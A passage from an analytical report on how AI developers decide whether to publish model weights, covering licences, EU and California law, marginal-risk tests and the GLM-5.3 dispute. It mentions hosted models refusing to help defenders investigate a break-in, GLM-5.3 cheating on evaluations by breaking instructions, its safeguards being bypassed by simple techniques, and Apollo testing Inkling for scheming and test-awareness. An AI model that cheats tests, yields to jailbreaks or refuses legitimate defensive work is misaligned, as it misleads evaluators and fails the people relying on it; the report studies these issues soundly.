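| August 2025 | To publish Grok 3 | In about six months, so around late February 2026 | xAI had not published it by late November 2026 |
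| February 8, 2026 | "Yes", when someone asked about publishing Grok 3 | None | As above |

Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, recorded the third promise the day after the Grok 2 release. By the summer of 2026, Reddit users were complaining that the promise had lapsed, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. Musk's company, by then part of SpaceX, had moved on to Grok 4.5, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July, and it released two more versions by late September. By any reasonable reading, Grok 3 had therefore met the condition of having a mature successor.

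Musk's promise was specific enough for the public to see that he had missed the date. "About six months" allows some slack, but not nine months. A newly discovered danger might justify a delay, though Musk had made no exception for one. A model from February 2025 was also unlikely to be more dangerous than the open-weight models of late 2026.

xAI did publish other things in the meantime. TechBriefly mentions the recommendation algorithm of the social network X, released in January 2026. In July xAI published the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, after a backlash over a feature that had uploaded users' private files. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes one user who saw the tool upload passwords and documents. Publishing that code let outsiders inspect the tool, but gave them no model to run.

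The Grok 2 release was also more restricted than Musk's phrase "open source" implies. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* says the licence allows free research and non-commercial use, sets conditions on commercial use, and bars people from using Grok 2 to train other large models. xAI says the model needs eight processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. A year-old model on those terms is of little use to most businesses, so xAI gives up little by releasing it.

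### Four economic pressures

In 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." The remark is quoted in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* by RedMonk, which advises technology companies, including Amazon and Google. Garman's point is sound for a company deciding whether to build a model, but once the model exists, the company has already spent the money, whether or not it publishes the weights.

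Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, earns $4 million a month from hosting a model. If it published the weights, other companies would host the model too, and Larkfield's income would fall to $1 million. It expects the publicity and new developers to be worth $2 million a month, which is less than the $3 million it would lose, so it keeps the weights private. A year later, most customers have moved to a newer model, and the old one earns $500,000 a month. Larkfield can now lose at most that amount, so if publication is still worth $2 million a month, it should publish. The cost of training doesn't affect either decision, because that money is already spent.

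Companies are therefore likely to stop building open models unless another business can cover the training cost. RedMonk's examples of such businesses include Nvidia's sales of the processors that models run on, IBM's consulting, and Google's and Meta's advertising. China also has an $8 billion national investment fund for AI. Startups without such support depend on investors' patience, and Meinhardt and Nong consider it uncertain whether the Chinese companies' strategies are viable in the long term.

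Not every large model costs billions, though. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. If we assume that each processor ran for 90 days and cost $2.50 an hour to rent, the computing would have cost about $16 million. Research, staff and failed experiments would add to that, but a company can afford to give away a model this cheap purely for marketing.

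If revenue from hosted access decided which weights were released, developers would keep their best-selling models private and publish models that had stopped earning much. Meta's practice in October 2026 fits this, as does xAI's original rule. Grok 3 does not, because its weights were still private in late 2026, when it must have been earning very little. Kimi K3 does not fit either, because Moonshot published the weights of this flagship model within two weeks and relied on its licence to protect its hosting income.

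RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often take 100 days or more. It attributes most of today's delays to commercial motives, but the figures alone can't support that conclusion. For instance, RedMonk counts 96 days for Llama 3.1, from Meta's preview of the 405B model in April 2024 to its release, and Meta was still training the model for part of that time.

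**Copying from outputs.** A rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is a form of distillation, the technique Google uses to make Gemma from Gemini. A developer that hosts its model can look for customers who do this and close their accounts. A rival that has the weights can generate as many answers as its processors allow without the developer noticing.

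Fear of copying should lead a developer to close its models when they are clearly ahead, since a rival learns little from an inferior model. It should also lead developers that publish weights to use licences that restrict training other models with them, as xAI did with Grok 2. RedMonk thinks this fear partly explains why American companies are increasingly reluctant to publish weights. But keeping weights private gives only partial protection, because people can also copy from an API. American complaints about Chinese distillation, which RedMonk calls unsubstantiated, concern models whose weights were never published.

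**Undercutting competitors.** A free model puts pressure on the prices that closed developers can charge. A company with few paying customers has little to lose, so it should favour open weights while it is behind and close its models as it catches up. Meta's move from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark partly fits this pattern, although Muse Spark ranked only fourth on one leading index when Meta withheld its weights. Baidu moved the other way. Meinhardt and Nong note that it had pursued a closed strategy but began publishing some of its flagship models as other Chinese companies' open models spread.

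A company can also undercut competitors without publishing weights. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes both SpaceX and Meta as challengers that combine strong performance with low prices. SpaceX's Grok 4.6 was private and scored about the same as one of OpenAI's best models on the Artificial Analysis index. The wish to undercut rivals explains why a company might publish weights, but it doesn't reliably predict which companies will.

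### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must:

- prepare technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to businesses that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public. The other two duties still apply. For example, Google has published a training-data summary for Gemma 4, and AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) rates how clear and useful that summary is.

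To qualify, a model must have an open licence. European Commission guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require large users to buy a separate licence. Grok 2 and Muse Spark Open would not qualify under their current terms. Mistral Large 3 meets the licence requirement because it has an Apache licence.

As Constantin explains, the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add others. The exemption stops there because it is meant to spare developers paperwork about models that outsiders can already inspect. An attack on a power grid using a model does the same damage whatever the model's licence, and public weights may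 make the attack easier.

The threshold gives small models some advantage. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token of text. The largest Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, would therefore need about 54 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 calculations. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 on about 14 trillion tokens, and a similar amount would put the largest Gemma 4 at roughly a quarter of the threshold. This gives Google a legal reason to keep Gemma small, though probably a minor one, since it has to prepare more demanding documentation for Gemini anyway.

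Above the threshold, open and closed developers have the same formal duties to test their models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can fully comply only if it has kept the weights private. The law therefore favours hosting for the strongest models without requiring it.

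### Duties to write a framework

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet the Act's requirements. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, set risk levels in advance and release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The chapter names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek chose almost the same four areas for its December 2026 policy and used the EU's term "systemic risk". This suggests DeepSeek wrote the policy partly with European law in mind, though it could also have borrowed the categories for convenience.

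California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, and publish a report about each new frontier model by the time they release it. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

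This changes the consequences of stating a criterion in advance. If Larkfield were covered by the law and had written that it would withhold any model that solved more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks, publishing one that solved 46 could now lead to a fine as well as damage to its reputation. That makes a specific promise more credible, but it also gives Larkfield's lawyers a reason to replace the number with a phrase such as "after considering all relevant evidence", since the law lets developers choose their own thresholds. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the damage to its reputation may matter more.

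### Is publishing weights illegal anywhere?

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 prohibits developers from publishing weights. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but they can still choose to release them. In January 2025 the US government adopted export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, exempting published weights, then withdrew the rule in May. China's proposed export controls could require permission for some releases, but they were still a draft when the comment period ended in November 2026.

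A particular release could still be unlawful, for instance if it violated a court order or infringed someone else's copyright. Even without a ban, a developer might also have a legal reason for caution if it feared lawsuits after an attack.

Governments could also restrict the use of open weights. RedMonk reports that in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, senior US officials raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter opposing limits on open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day after it appeared. Such a ban would reduce the commercial benefit Chinese developers get from publishing weights, but it would do little to stop criminals from downloading them.

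### Licences that leave out Europeans

Some developers publish weights for everyone except people in certain places. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence denied individuals living in the EU and companies based there the rights to the versions that could interpret images. Meta did the same with Llama 4. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models. In July 2024, Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for its decision to withhold models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and a dispute over using Europeans' posts as training data was probably more important than the Act. Tencent has excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models.

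These exclusions look like attempts to avoid legal duties, since licence terms do little to stop misuse. They also give competitors a selling point. Microsoft, which offers Mistral Large 3 through its cloud service, promotes the model's "worldwide availability without regional restrictions".

It is unclear how well developers could enforce such clauses. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers model weights. If copyright does not cover them, a developer may have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got the weights from a third party and never accepted the terms.

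## Does comparison with models already available make a workable test?

Laws and licences can make a release costly, but they do not establish how dangerous the weights are. Developers that assess this danger often compare their model with what people can already get, to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's tiers depend on this comparison.

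### The case for comparison

Kapoor and colleagues made the fullest argument for this approach in 2024. On their view, it isn't enough to show that someone could use an open model to write a phishing email. People wrote such emails long before language models existed, and email providers already filter them. What matters is how much extra harm follows from publishing the weights. They proposed six steps for finding out:

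1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In the phishing case, these steps might show that the attackers are not limited by their writing. They also need a list of addresses, a server that filters have not yet blocked and a way to move stolen money, and a more fluent model helps little with those.

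Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. This lack of evidence undermines confident warnings and confident reassurance about open models equally.

The NTIA, the US agency that had asked for comments on open weights, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report. It considered the risks and benefits that public weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

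The practical case for comparison is strong. Withholding a model deprives researchers and businesses of it, and makes nobody safer if attackers can download an equivalent elsewhere. An absolute threshold could still require developers to withhold the model in that case.

### Many small steps

The main objection is that each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the standard OpenAI used for gpt-oss "a moving target".

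Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, and several rivals test their models on 100 tasks involved in shutting down a hospital's computer network. At the start, the best model already online solves 40. Each developer publishes a new model if, after worst-case fine-tuning, it solves at most five more tasks than the best model already online at the time. Experts believe that an amateur could carry out the whole attack with a model that solves more than 60.

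| Release | Tasks solved | Increase over the previous model | Comparison rule alone | Comparison rule and a ceiling of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| Second | 49 | 5 | Publish | Publish |
| Third | 53 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| Fourth | 58 | 5 | Publish | Publish |
| Fifth | 62 | 4 | Publish | Withhold |
| Sixth | 67 | 5 | Publish | Withhold |

Under the comparison rule alone, developers release all six models. The best model online goes from 40 tasks to 67, and amateurs can attack hospitals, though no developer added more than five tasks. If everyone also follows the ceiling, the best model online stops at 58. The ceiling makes the comparison stricter too, because with the fifth model still private, the sixth would add nine tasks to what is online and fail both rules.

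Real tests are also imprecise. If this one had a margin of error of six tasks, each of the six developers could honestly report no clear increase over the previous model. Only someone who compared the sixth model with the original would notice the gain of 27 tasks.

A developer could exploit the rule as well. If Larkfield had a model that solved 50 tasks and the best one already online solved 40, it could publish a half-trained version that solved 45, wait a month and then publish the finished one.

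Someone has to choose a ceiling and defend it, and it works only if every capable developer observes it. Suppose a rival ignores the ceiling and publishes the model that solves 62 tasks. Larkfield must still withhold one that solves 63, so its customers lose a useful model while attackers lose almost nothing. But if Larkfield releases its model too, the least careful developer has set the limit for everyone. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable evaluations.

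Developers can avoid this gradual rise by comparing new models with a baseline fixed at a date, as OpenAI did when it chose the tools of 2021 for its biology threshold. In the hospital example, allowing a total increase of 20 tasks over the original model gives the same answers as a ceiling of 60. The objection therefore applies only to comparison with a moving baseline.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines gave one of the clearest accounts of how a developer used marginal risk to justify a release. On July 15, 2026, it published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and sound. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models.

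The company's internal tests had three parts. The first tested Inkling and a smaller version on knowledge of weapons and hacking, and on applying that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model operates software. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. The company found both models comparable to other open-weight models in all three parts.

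Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's general rules.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model knew when someone was testing it.

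Finally, the company ran the fine-tuning study in which variants trained to comply with harmful requests did no better than models already online. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes these variants as having their refusals suppressed. That is a milder attack than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which also trained the model to get better at biology and hacking.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, which is plausible, at least for hacking. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work through typed commands, Inkling scored 63.8%, while the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, Inkling scored 54.3% and GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%. An attacker choosing between the two would probably have picked GLM-5.2. But the model card includes no scores for weapons or hacking, and the company did not say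 how large an increase in risk would count as material, so outsiders can't check the comparison that decided the release.

The baseline also varied. The company compared Inkling with open-weight models for weapons and hacking, but with public frontier models for loss of control, where it found Inkling well below them. The model card gives audio scores for Inkling and one closed model but for no other open-weight model, so it is hard to tell what a fair comparison for harmful audio would have been.

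Comparison with other models can excuse a known flaw. In Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines Lab reports that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests disguised as role-play or phrased indirectly, and adds that this is "consistent with what you would see from any open-weight model". It advises developers to put filters around the model. Attackers won't add them, though responsible businesses may. And if every developer accepts a weakness because its rivals have it too, none of them has a reason to fix it.

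Thinking Machines recognised that its main test was incomplete, writing that a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It had also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This improves on comparing scores alone, because a novice might get further with a model that can interpret a photograph of the equipment than with one that scores the same on chemistry but cannot process images.

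The company also asks whether society is ready for a model, and says that one it holds back today may become less risky as defences improve. A comparison of models can't show whether defences have improved or rivals have released similar models. Suppose Larkfield withholds its 67-task model and finds a year later that publishing it would add little risk. Hospitals may have repaired their networks, or rivals may have published models that solve 66 tasks. Larkfield's model passes the test in both cases, but hospitals are safer than before only in the first.

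Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning them. It followed its own advice on staged release with its next model, Inkling 2 Small, which it launched through Tinker on November 5 with the weights still private. Thinking Machines Lab said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete, but it did not say what result would change that plan. Inkling 2 Small was also closer to the best open-weight models than Inkling had been. It scored 25.4% on FrontierCode, a programming test, compared with 17.3% for Kimi K3 and 28.5% for a DeepSeek model, so a finding of no added risk would need better evidence than it did for Inkling.

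### How fast the baseline moves

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

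The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack without human help. One range had about 20 computers and required a 32-step attack, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking, so it was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

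AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The ranges also lack defenders who respond to an attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put the gap at about four months for hacking and six months overall. Neither estimate applies to biology, and AISI warns against extending its own estimate to other abilities.

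These figures suggest that failing a marginal-risk test usually just delays a release. If a developer withholds a model because it hacks as well as the best closed ones, somebody else will probably release an equally capable open model within about half a year, and the developer can then release its own. The delay may still be worthwhile. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

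Scores alone can also understate what an open model adds, because price matters to attackers. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, but someone running V4-Pro privately would pay a different amount.

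### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 and the talk in Washington of banning American companies from using Chinese models made this disagreement public. On July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to the government, compared open weights with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose products now support most of the internet and many military and scientific systems.

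Anthropic did not sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Amodei replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated one. In Anthropic's statement, he said his greater concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not it published the weights. His lesser concern was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk, but said a ban on American businesses would not reduce it because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

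Instead, Amodei asked for stricter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Startup and university models below that level of capability would be exempt from testing.

The proposal would test open and closed models in the same way, which is fairer than judging them by category. But Amodei did not say what result should stop a release, or whether a model should pass because an equally dangerous one was already online. Two regulators who accepted the proposal could therefore run identical tests on the 63-task model and reach opposite decisions.

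Amodei also disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the reverse was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

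The comparison with software is weaker than the letter's supporters suggest. Volunteers who find a mistake in an open-source program can repair it, and most users want the repair. A model that is good at hacking is dangerous because of that skill, which works as intended, so there is no mistake to repair.

The best concrete evidence that open models help defenders comes from Hugging Face, whose team used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused to help. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes the attack to OpenAI's agents. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the attack accidental and cites it as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

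The episode shows that filters on hosted models can block defenders in an emergency. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face despite being months behind the frontier, so the episode doesn't show that defenders also need public weights for the strongest hacking models. Providers can loosen restrictions for approved security teams, but a team that hasn't arranged this before an attack may not get approval in time.

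Every prominent participant had money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors needed to run downloaded models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit when open models come under more scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei's other two proposals, chip controls and limits on distillation, would also help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors.

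Commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position, however. Google and OpenAI also earn their AI income mainly from closed models, but both signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) said this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three share. Signing may have required little of the other two, because opposing restrictions on open models did not commit them to publishing their own best ones.

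### GLM-5.3

Two and a half weeks after Amodei's statement, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which gave the disagreement a concrete case. Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it came third behind those two among the models Z.AI tested.

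Z.AI first gave the model to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote its open-weight framework with Z.AI staff, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best. OpenAI had signed the Nvidia letter three weeks earlier. A company can consistently oppose a ban on a whole category of models and consider one of them too dangerous, but the letter did not specify what OpenAI would consider too dangerous.

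Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in Anthropic's own tests, the model could build complete, working attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had done in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the main result as 50 successful attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

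Whether GLM-5.3 passes a marginal-risk test depends on which models count as already available. CAISI had judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, so it clearly improved on the other models people could download. But it added no new ability if closed models also count, because Mythos Preview could already do about as well.

The comparison with closed models is misleading here, though. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so an ordinary criminal could not use it. Fable 5 was on general sale, but with safeguards. An attacker can get only what a hosted model's safeguards let through, which may be much less than the model can do. A fair baseline would therefore count only what attackers can actually get from hosted models. Against that baseline, Fasano and colleagues make a convincing case that GLM-5.3 added to the risk.

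Anthropic's evidence has limits. The company tried simple techniques, and more elaborate ones may work against Claude. It was also comparing a competitor's product with its own. Its criticism of GLM-5.3's weak safeguards matters less than it first appears, because anyone with the weights could have trained away stronger refusals.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If a model can reach a correct answer by breaking a test's rules, its score may also overstate the skill being tested, which affects any comparison between models that cheat at different rates.

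Lambert replied to Anthropic on October 6. According to Blanco's summary, he argued that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly linked GLM-5.3 to a serious attack more than a month after its weights came out. The lack of a known attack is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weak evidence that the model is safe. Attackers who run it on their own machines leave no record with Z.AI, and victims may never learn which model an intruder used. A few weeks is also a short time to plan and carry out a serious attack.

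Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. They prefer to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, whose members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Glasswing members had more than four months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, while Z.AI's partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3. How much either period helped depends on how many of the flaws software owners fixed, since finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself.

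Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if American developers stopped publishing weights, attackers would still have the Chinese ones, and the United States would have less influence over how safe they were. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. If the government kept those standards fixed, they would not loosen each time someone published a more dangerous model, as a test based on comparison with rival models would.

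The release of GLM-5.3 has changed the result of this comparison for other developers. A model with its hacking ability would have added a good deal of risk compared with the other open-weight models of early August. But a developer that finished an equally capable model in September could truthfully report that publishing it would add very little risk.

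## Were the criteria stated in advance, and were they followed?

A developer can choose a comparison that suits its decision, so it matters when the developer made that choice public. The table sorts fifteen decisions by whether the developer published its main criterion before the decision, with it, or later, and divides the criteria published beforehand into specific and vague ones.

| Decision | Main criterion | First published | Timing | Deciding test results public? | Did the decision match? |
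|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold GPT-2 (February 2019) | Danger of malicious use | 2018 | In advance, vague | No, only writing samples | Too vague to tell |
| Release GPT-2 in full (November 2019) | No alarming misuse or research finding | August 2019 | In advance, vague | Yes | Too vague to tell |
| Keep GPT-3 private (June 2020) | Income, running costs, control of misuse | June 2020 | With the decision | No test cited | No prior criterion |
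| Limit LLaMA to researchers (February 2023) | Research use only | February 2023 | With the decision | No test cited | No prior criterion |
| Keep GPT-4 private (March 2023) | Competition and safety | March 2023 | With the decision | No test cited | No prior criterion |
| Hold back Llama 2 34B (July 2023) | Unfinished red-teaming | July 2023 | With the decision | Partly | No prior criterion |
| Release Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | No dangerous leap in ability | April 2024 | In advance, vague | Partly, without effect sizes | Too vague to tell |
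| Release gpt-oss (August 2025) | Below OpenAI's High level after hostile fine-tuning | April 2025 | In advance, vague | Yes, but not the cut-off scores | OpenAI says yes; outsiders can't check |
| Keep Muse Spark private (April 2026) | Biological risk | June 2026 | Later | No | No prior criterion cited |
| Release Inkling (July 2026) | No material added risk | July 2026 | With the decision | No, only a summary | No prior criterion |
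| Keep Muse Wonder private (October 2026) | Most advanced technology stays closed | October 2026 | With the decision | No test cited | No prior criterion |
| Release Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Meets the thresholds in Meta's framework | April 2026 | In advance, vague | Partly, with a full report promised | Meta says yes; outsiders can't check |
| Release Kimi K3.1 Pro (late 2026) | Less hacking skill after filtering | With the model | With the decision | Partly, one in-house test | No prior criterion |
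| Release Hy4 (late 2026) | Less hacking skill after filtering | With the model | With the decision | Unclear | No prior criterion |
| Publish older Grok models (2025–2026) | The next version is out and stable | February 2025 | In advance, specific | No test cited | Not for Grok 3 |

Only one of the fifteen criteria was both specific and public before the decision. Five were public beforehand but vague, eight appeared with the decision, and one appeared about two months later.

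The one specific criterion is xAI's, and it concerns a model's age rather than its danger. Three of the five vague criteria were so loose that no decision could have broken them. OpenAI and Meta say that gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open met the other two, but neither company has published enough for anyone to check. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that any developer in the table set a specific safety condition, tested a model against it and did what it had promised, nor can they prove that any developer broke such a condition.

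Developers had published some criterion before four of the seven releases of new models, but before only one of the seven decisions to withhold or restrict weights, the GPT-2 decision. No developer in the table kept weights private because a published score crossed a limit it had announced earlier. Safety thresholds may still have stopped some models, since a company may never announce a model that fails a test. The table covers prominent decisions rather than a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for smaller developers.

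### Decisions that could go in another class

The table's strictest judgement is on gpt-oss. OpenAI had named the danger level and the kind of test almost four months before the release, far more than most developers did, but it did not publish its biology cut-off. Muse Spark Open is similar. Meta's April framework includes a numerical screen for hacking, but Meta did not restate its thresholds in October. A more generous reader could count both criteria as specific, which would raise the total from one to three, but the results would still be uncheckable.

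Muse Spark is classed as "later", though it could be classed as "in advance" because Meta's framework covered biological weapons before Alexandr Wang gave his explanation in June. In April, Meta had announced only that it planned an open version, so nobody outside the company could have known that biology was the reason. Giving a developer credit for an old rule that it first cites months after the decision would defeat the purpose of checking dates.

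In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. That prediction arguably covers GPT-3 and GPT-4 as well as GPT-2, but OpenAI's explanations for the two later models relied heavily on income and competition, which the prediction did not address. Reclassifying GPT-3 and GPT-4 would give seven vague criteria and six that appeared with the decision.

The timing of Muse Wonder is borderline. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the model on October 12, with access through an API and a programming tool. Wang's explanation came a few days later, and IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026) reported it on October 16. The table counts the announcement and the explanation as simultaneous because they came in the same week.

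Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 fit the table least well. Moonshot and Tencent each described a precaution they had taken, but neither named a result that would have led them to keep the weights private.

### Five recurring gaps

Some developers have had no written rule to follow. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had not published the framework they had promised, including all three Chinese signatories. If a company has set no thresholds, no one can check its release decisions against them. One of the three was Zhipu, now called Z.AI, whose staff helped write an open-weight framework a year later.

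Other developers had a rule too vague to break. In March 2024, four months before it published Llama 3.1 405B, Meta (2024) told the US government that it released AI responsibly, which it described as designing AI around privacy, fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability and similar principles. It is hard to think of a model that this description would have required Meta to withhold. Meta also said it was "not dogmatic" about open source, which left it free to withhold any model it chose.

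A third gap is that test results can stay private. In its 2026 framework, Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model and may remove trade secrets from the reports it publishes. Outsiders therefore can't know beforehand which tests will count, and may not see all the results. DeepSeek disclosed less. It published the weights of V3.2 in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests before release, though Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that it might have run some without reporting them. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but a later model might be, and a developer that never reports its tests would not alert outsiders to the change.

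*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the wider problem that companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results. It also notes that several have delayed or restricted models because of internal tests. Private testing can therefore affect decisions, although outsiders can't tell how often it does.

Musk has missed the date he gave for releasing Grok 3's weights, and Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open later than it had suggested. It is harder to tell whether Meta has broken its rule on safety reports, which its framework says are due "in a timely manner". Meta released Muse Spark Open before publishing the full report, so the answer depends on how long a delay still counts as "timely".

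Finally, a developer can change a rule close to the decision. Meta published its revised framework on April 8, 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, and called the new version more rigorous, which in some respects it was. But Meta must have known a good deal about Muse Spark by then, so readers can't treat the new rules as a commitment Meta made before knowing the results.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

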